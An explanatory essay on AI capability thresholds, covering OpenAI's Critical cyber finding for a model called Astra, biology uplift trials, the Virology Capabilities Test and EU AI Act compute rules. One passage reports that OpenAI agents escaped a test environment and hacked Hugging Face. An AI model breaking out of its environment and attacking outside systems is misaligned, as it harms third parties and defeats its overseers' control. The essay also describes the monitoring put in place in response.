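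All four cut-offs are based on how well experts did, but they are fixed. The virology cut-off, for example, stays at 31% however well the next group of virologists does.

The cut-offs for the Critical level in biology have weaker support. OpenAI introduced three new tests for this level with Astra and concedes for each that setting a threshold is difficult. It relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The cut-off is an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation in the laboratory results, and Astra reached 0.40. Astra also fell short on the other three tests in the current set.

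Numbers are rarer in the definitions themselves, and the main ones concern the speed of AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or looks set to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If better hardware and algorithms together normally amount to a ninefold scale-up in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. That number is precise, but no benchmark can show whether one fine-tuned model has reached it, because it describes the pace of the whole field or company.

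### Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity

Astra was also the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, meaning systems with strong extra defences, without human intervention.
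- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

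By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence for a formal finding, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript code. OpenAI gave this result limited weight because Astra's training data might have included the flaws. On one task, for example, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

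Trials on widely used software came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate trial, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built an attack that gave an ordinary user full control, all in less than 12 hours.

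Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

It was debatable whether this evidence met the zero-day condition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described its own trials on one browser and one operating system, and didn't specify how many systems would count as "many". A stricter reading of the condition could have kept Astra at High, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading despite the delay and expense.

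OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical partly because it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also below Critical. Because the threshold is fixed, a model that is no more capable than one below it must also be below it. This reasoning works only if OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol correctly.

OpenAI also took action that summer for reasons other than the threshold. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in an incident that did not involve Astra. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that the incident led the company to pause much of its model development for two weeks.

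OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the effects of the 7 August finding. OpenAI extended its existing monitoring of tool use in training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. The company also applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and a significant number of projects remained on hold until they met those rules.

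OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restricted cyber abilities. In the company's tests, the model completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. The difference came from the safeguards, since the model's capability was the same in both cases.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, although its framework required it to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, observed that the company had not yet figured out how to respond. In August 2026 the revision was still a plan. OpenAI continued work that met its new rules, built the safeguards as it went, and announced the formal finding together with its judgement that the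 safeguards were sufficient. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but the company itself decided when Astra had crossed it and what had to follow.

### Vague wording, near misses and models already over the line

That freedom comes partly from the wording of the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so outsiders could not easily predict a company's decision or check whether it had kept its word. The study graded only written commitments. A company can behave better than its policy requires, as OpenAI arguably did when it classified Astra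 as Critical on debatable evidence, but it could also behave worse without clearly breaking the policy.

Defining the levels by test scores instead of words would create a different problem, because tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two tests that it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative, and it is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests. If its policy had defined High as a score on one of the retired tests, it would have had to rewrite the definition. Companies could keep the verbal definitions and still give outsiders something to check by publishing the tests and cut-offs before they run them.

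A fixed threshold also has no effect until a model reaches it. If the threshold is 60%, a model that scores 59% is treated the same as one that scores 20%, although a slight modification would raise the first model above the threshold. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because someone who runs no tests may make the next modification.

Developers reply that they act before a model reaches the threshold. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before its next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark lower but still significant risks. One covers models that could help cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they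 could undermine human control. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a level, and its August statement about Astra had much the same effect as an alert threshold.

Alert thresholds set below the critical level make near misses less dangerous but do not eliminate them, because a model can also fall just short of an alert threshold. How far below the critical level the alert threshold should be depends on how much capability a modification can add before anyone tests the model again. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google's response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether it was.

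The highest capability threshold does not separate variants of a model that are all above it. A bank's version of Astra, fine-tuned to summarise loan applications, would still count as Critical if it kept the original's skills, and so would a version with twice the original's success rate at breaking into networks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has since added safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it takes more time to meet its safety standards. To distinguish between such variants, a developer still has to examine what each modification changed.

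## Thresholds set by comparison with people or with other models

OpenAI took several of its biology thresholds from experts' scores. Examiners have long distinguished between two ways of interpreting a score. A criterion-referenced test compares each candidate with a fixed standard, as in a driving test, which everyone who drives well enough passes. A norm-referenced test compares candidates with a group. If a university admits the top 100 applicants, for example, a candidate's chances depend on who else applied.

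The usual norm-referenced score is the percentile rank. If *n* people take a test and *b* of them score lower than the model, then, ignoring ties, the model's rank is

*PR* = 100 × *b* / *n*

A population-norm threshold is a cut-off on this number or on another comparison with a group of people or models. A developer can also test the group once and use the resulting score as a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did.

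A score of 40% on a hard test could be very poor or very good, and comparing it with the scores of people or other models makes it easier to interpret. Like a fixed threshold, a threshold based on such a comparison doesn't require assessing the original model.

### Human skill as the scarce input

The argument for comparing models with people is that skill has been harder to acquire than information. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe specialised expertise and unwritten technical knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to developing biological weapons. If a shortage of skilled people holds attackers back, the most useful thing to know about a model is which of those people it can replace.

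Anthropic uses this reasoning in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to carry out a whole project, from designing a weapon to using it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define most of the terms. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. "Otherwise" means if the best AI models were those of 2023. The small number of specialists could be, for example, hundreds.

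This threshold is much higher than the company's threshold for known weapons, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. A team with several PhDs already has most ordinary skills, so the model must supply what the team lacks. The 2023 baseline also avoids a circular comparison, in which a team that already had a strong model might no longer need the specialist, so a new model of the same strength would seem to replace nobody.

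"Hundreds" doesn't specify how many specialists are in the group. A model as good as the 900th-best specialist in the world would cross the threshold if the group has 900 members, but not if it has 200. No one can test the threshold directly, because the project would be a crime. The nearest lawful experiment would set similar teams a harmless project of equal difficulty, give some of them the model and others a specialist, and compare the results. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed any of its thresholds.

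SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, had its own scientists question a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but they still had to make up for its limits in judgement and perspective. This suggests the model is more a capable assistant to a specialist than a replacement for one.

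If a model can replace a specialist in every part of the work except one, training it on that part alone could take it over the threshold without much effect on its general benchmark scores. For models at this level, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. An assessment of the released model alone would not support that argument.

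### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test that ranks models against specialists is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025. Each question describes a practical laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, which other experts reviewed and edited in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image. SecureBio left out some material that it considered too hazardous.

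For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in their self-declared areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one, so scores look low. For example, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

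The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median virologist.

Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on OpenAI's troubleshooting test, which also has 322 questions and appears to be the same test.

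A model's percentile rank can't rise once it has beaten everyone. Suppose someone fine-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol and raised its score from 54% to 70%. Its rank would stay at 100, and a rule based on ranks would miss the 16-point gain. Below that ceiling, how much a gain raises a model's rank depends on how closely the experts' scores are bunched. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and was in the 81st percentile, and o3, which scored 6.2 points more, ranked 13 percentile points higher. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points more than o3 but could rank at most 6 percentile points higher.

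The answer key also limits what the test can measure, because it records what a few virologists agreed was right. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying their field's consensus, and that models are surprisingly good at it because their training data contain so much of that consensus. A model that can identify the consensus should give good advice on standard methods. But a specialist who is right when colleagues are wrong gets no credit on the test, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns work that goes beyond what the field knows.

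### Novices with and without AI

A model that outscores virologists on written questions may still be little help to someone with no lab experience. Uplift trials test this by giving some participants access to AI and others only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of digital biology tasks, including the VCT. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, using AI on every other task. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several leading models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

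The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the difference because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. The adjusted success rates were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4.

The gain on the VCT was larger. The table lists it with the other results on that test, though the groups did not all answer the same questions.

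| Who or what took the test | Help available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Internet | 5.1% |
| Virologists, in their own areas | Any source except AI and colleagues | 22.1% |
| Novices | Internet and AI | 27.7% |
| o3 | – | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | – | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | About 54% |

Novices with AI also scored higher than unaided experts on a test about dangerous human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%. On general molecular biology they scored lower than experts, 25.3% to 32.5%, although the best model alone scored 49.2%. On several tests, people with AI did worse than the AI by itself, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. People can therefore show a large uplift on a written test while doing little more than passing on the model's answer.

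In a laboratory, a person has to put the answer into practice. The largest trial of this kind is the 153-participant trial that CSIS described. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that models had begun to outperform experts on biology tests, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Earlier laboratory studies were rare, and some had ten participants or fewer.

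*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study from the summer of 2025. Novices worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is widely used in gene therapy. Everyone received four hours of training, after which half the participants could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

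Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain that gap (*P* = 0.059). They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

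The trial offers only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect from those models with those users. The models were also more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

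Even so, about 95% of participants with access to o3 failed to finish, although the model had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Weaknesses of human comparison groups

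The quality of a threshold based on people depends on which people are chosen. The VCT recruited virologists partly at a conference and required only one year of graduate-level research, although the average was almost six. In the laboratory trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience in testing language models and writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the AI than ordinary novices would. Neither trial studied a team like the one in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which has recent PhDs and millions of dollars.

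The groups are also often small. OpenAI based its cut-off for finding errors in unpublished protocols on the scores of 12 scientists. The third-highest of those scores is close to the group's 80th percentile. If that score was the cut-off and the 12 were a random sample of all such scientists, the 95% interval for its position in the whole population would run from the 52nd to the 95th percentile. A similar calculation for the 36 virologists behind OpenAI's virology cut-off gives a range from about the 64th to the 90th percentile.

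Small samples are even less informative about the very best people. If 8% of all virologists were better than a model, a random group of 36 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. In a field of 10,000, that 8% would be 800 people, about the size of the group in Anthropic's threshold. So a model can beat every expert tested and still be worse than all the specialists who matter most. Many experts also answer only some of the questions. On SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, the one person GPT-5.5 did not outperform had answered only two questions.

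Motivation is harder to measure. Most people who took the written tests for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers mention this as a reason to think that nobody cheated, but it also gave them no financial reason to try hard. Participants in the laboratory trial could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas a real attacker could work on them every evening for a year.

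These flaws can make a developer act too early or too late. If experts make little effort, their scores fall, so models surpass them sooner and the developer acts earlier than it needed to. Low effort among novices can delay action, because people who give up early never reach the point where a good model would have helped them, and the trial then understates the uplift. A developer can therefore tolerate a mediocre expert baseline more easily than a mediocre uplift trial.

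The VCT's design and results also answer some of the criticism. Virologists answered questions in their strongest areas, which should have raised their scores, though the time limit and the ban on asking colleagues worked against them. A more generous procedure might narrow the gap, but it would have to more than double the experts' average score to match the latest models. With a gap that large, the exact percentile matters much less than it would near a cut-off.

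Even with better samples, a percentile would not give the probability of harm, which also depends on whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, whether they can get the materials and whether the authorities notice. The laboratory trial provided premises, equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their judgement, but it means they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

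Any human baseline has the further problem that people's abilities change when they use AI. With mid-2025 models, the novices' average score on the VCT rose from far below that of unaided virologists to slightly above it. The expert baseline excluded AI, and when SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no. If a later group of experts used the best available model and copied its answers, they would score as well as the model. The model would then appear average, although its usefulness to an attacker had not changed. A baseline of people working without AI avoids this problem, but it will become less representative of scientists as more of them use AI.

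### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the model's provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

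The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the level of capability in the definition is not fixed, and that the Commission expects it to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Until the Commission adopts other criteria, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. A provider can contest this but must prove that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results, forecasts and other evidence. Safeguards are not grounds for exempting a model.

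One argument for a relative definition is that people have the least experience with the most advanced models. The definition also limits the heaviest duties to a few companies. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, so a relative definition can miss dangerous models below the top. If fifty models could help someone make a weapon, the fiftieth would add to the danger even if it were far less capable than the best. The definition would also cover the best model even if no model could help make a weapon.

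How the definition affects a modified model depends on who modified it. The Commission treats a model that its original provider develops further as the same model, so the provider's own fine-tuning does not create a new model to classify. The provider must still assess the risks as the model changes. A downstream modifier may have to notify the Commission if it makes a large enough change to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

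### Ranking models by a single score

The Act does not explain how to tell which models are among the most advanced. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers a method. The study belongs to the same European Commission series as Pacchiardi and colleagues' work on modified models.

The regulator first chooses a varied set of benchmarks and collects the scores of many models. The study's example uses 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro for broad academic knowledge, GPQA-diamond for hard science questions, MATH-level-5 for difficult math and HumanEval for programming. The regulator then puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread.

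Next comes principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the first such combination can serve as a measure of general capability. In the example it accounted for 69% of the variation. With each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

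*Score* = 3.27 × *G* + 2.60 × *P* + 2.30 × *M* + 1.98 × *H* − 5.25

Here *G* is the model's result on GPQA-diamond, *P* its result on MMLU-Pro, *M* on the mathematics test and *H* on the programming test.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, but only as an illustration, because they think the enforcement authority should make the choice. To save money, weak models, such as those scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro, could be exempted from further tests. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

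A modification can easily move a model across such a cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the example, just below GPT-4o. If fine-tuning added two percentage points to its GPQA-diamond result and changed nothing else, its score would rise by 0.065 to about 1.01, above the cut-off. A gain that small on a general science test is almost no evidence that the model has become more dangerous.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose a model has the same scores as GPT-4o, and someone fine-tunes it on virology papers. It becomes much better at troubleshooting virus experiments but loses three points in mathematics. Its score falls to about 0.92, so by this measure it is no longer one of the most advanced models, although its dangerous capability has grown. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks must match the abilities of interest, and that programming tests would be no use for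 assessing biology. They also did not try to decide whether their score alone should determine which models carry systemic risk.

Testing errors can also distort the ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer. The data list Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the difficult mathematics test, which is hard to believe given GPT-4o's 48%. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and warn that a real version would need much more care.

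The overall order of the models was fairly stable. Adding random errors to the scores, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, made only about 4% of the pairs of models change places. This is encouraging for ranking models but less so for setting a threshold, because a threshold depends on comparing the reference model with models that have similar scores, and those pairs are the most likely to change places.

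A developer might also make its model score badly on purpose to avoid regulation. The study's main answer is that customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor product. It also proposes banning training on the test questions and letting the regulator's own result override the developer's. The commercial deterrent is weaker for a downstream modifier that sells a specialised biology model, because few of its customers will care how well the model does mathematics.

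A regulator concerned about biological weapons could apply the same method to virology and molecular biology tests, using a reference model whose risks it had already examined. The virology model in the example would then rise in the ranking. The cut-off would correspond to a known level of danger as long as the regulator kept the same reference model.

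## Thresholds based on the amount of training

Anyone can apply a compute threshold without testing the model. Unlike a benchmark score, it works before the model exists. Developers reserve chips and money long before a large training run, so they can work out in advance whether the run will exceed the threshold. The AI Act relies on this and requires providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

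The estimate costs little to make. One method in the Commission's guidelines multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and *U* is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for 29 days on 5,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that. The fine-tuning uses about 5×10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor could check this figure against the company's bills and usage logs, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

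A compute threshold also gives companies legal certainty. Unlike a capability test, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer or which virologists to compare the model with. Before spending any money, a small company can find out whether a modification will bring new duties. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, admit that compute is a crude measure of capability but point out that the alternatives, including benchmark scores, are crude too.

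Researchers have also found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall at a regular rate as training compute grows, so more compute should produce a more capable model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer attention. Some false alarms are acceptable in a first filter if the next step is only a test. Missed models are a bigger problem, and modifications are easy to miss because they usually need little compute.

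### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 fill the gap in four steps:

1. The modifier must be separate from the original provider and not working on its behalf. Control of the weights may be an important factor, so a customer who uses the provider's own fine-tuning service may not count as the modifier.
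2. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.
3. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.
4. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces it. For a model with systemic risk, the line is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is one-third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

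The table applies these steps to the 5×10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning calculated above.

| Original model | Original compute | Line for the modification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 6×10²⁵, known | 2×10²⁵ | Below |
| Systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3×10²⁴ | Above |
| No systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3×10²² | Above |

In the first two rows, the company could be making the same modification to the same model. It becomes a provider in the second row only because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, which the original provider may have kept secret. The European Commission says the documentation that providers prepare for regulators must cover computing resources, but its list of what they must give downstream companies does not mention compute.

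A modifier can sometimes estimate the missing figure. For some language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens would have used about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, as in the first row.

This formula also explains why the Commission chose a relative line. Further training leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it cancels out:

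(6 × *P* × *D*new) / (6 × *P* × *D*original) = *D*new / *D*original

For ordinary further training, using one-third of the original compute means using one-third as much data. A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP would be stricter for larger models, because they need more compute to process the same data.

By the same calculation, a narrow modification can fall far below the threshold. A million virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens. Training the 25-trillion-token model on them once would take 0.04% of its original compute, less than 1/800 of the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

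Reinforcement learning could change this. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the total compute behind OpenAI's o1. If pre-training accounted for the other 60%, post-training used two-thirds as much compute as pre-training. A company that did proportionally as much post-training on someone else's pre-trained model would be well over the threshold.

### What a new provider has to do

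A modifier that becomes a provider must document what it changed, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for those data. If it is based outside the EU, it may also need a representative there. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the full duties for such models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

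A company that uses its modified model only internally may avoid these duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a recital of the Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The model must also not have systemic risk. CERRE warns that companies may find it hard to tell when an internal process has become "essential". A back-office tool can gradually come to support a service for customers.

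The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Any later training by the provider counts as part of the same model, and the provider must add it to the model's running total. The draft guidelines had allowed for such training to create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions.

As a result, the same training can have different consequences depending on who does it. Suppose a model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. If its provider adds another 2×10²⁴, the total reaches 1.1×10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the same training, it has used only 22% of the original compute, so the indicator does not make it a provider, even though the two resulting models could be identical. The consultation draft, which Hacker and Holweg discuss, would also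 have made a modifier a provider when the combined compute first crossed 10²⁵, but the final guidelines contain no such rule.

The Commission could still decide that the second company had made a significant change, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator and the guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one-third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to feel misled if the Commission later applied the broader test.

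### Whether the Commission has updated its thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed this threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The threshold was therefore on course to include many models that were not among the most advanced.

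The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to an update.

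At the start of May, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025.

Raising the threshold could also mean that some modifiers become providers at a lower amount of compute under the one-third rule. Suppose the Commission moved the presumption to 10²⁶ FLOP. The model trained with 6×10²⁵ FLOP would no longer meet it. Unless that model had systemic risk on other grounds, the fallback threshold for modifying it would drop from about 3.3×10²⁴ to 3.3×10²² FLOP. Modifiers who didn't know the original compute would then become providers with a hundredth as much compute, although with lighter duties.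 The Commission could avoid this by adding a fallback value for models between the old and new thresholds.

Enforcement has only recently begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office had previously relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to use its formal powers when those discussions fell short.

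### Four ways around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for methods that make a model more capable while keeping its counted training compute below a legal threshold. They focused on two thresholds for whole models, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ operations in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

**Fine-tuning.** The US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just under the limit, continued on general data and called the second stage fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They based this on a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the error was about 1%, so they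 looked for a 2% fall, large enough to be confident that the model had really improved. The compute needed is

(1 / 0.98)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. By the same formula, one-third more compute would reduce the error by about 4.2%.

The 15% threshold has a clearer basis than the Commission's one-third, but it marks the smallest general improvement that a researcher could reliably detect, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The formula also comes from training on broad data, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some fine-tuning methods have greatly improved performance with 1% of the original compute or less.

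Distillation takes far less compute than training an equally capable model from scratch. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can save up to about 90% of the compute. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled student model that falls below the threshold.

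The Commission's guidelines have since settled part of this question in developers' favour. A provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute used to generate training examples, including those it discards, unless the examples are publicly accessible. If a teacher took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, the student took 4×10²⁴, and generating the examples took 1×10²⁴, the student's official total is 5×10²⁴, half the amount that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

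Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option would be easy to apply but could subject a tiny model on a phone to the same rules as its teacher. The second requires an estimate of how much compute distillation saved, and the savings vary widely between methods.

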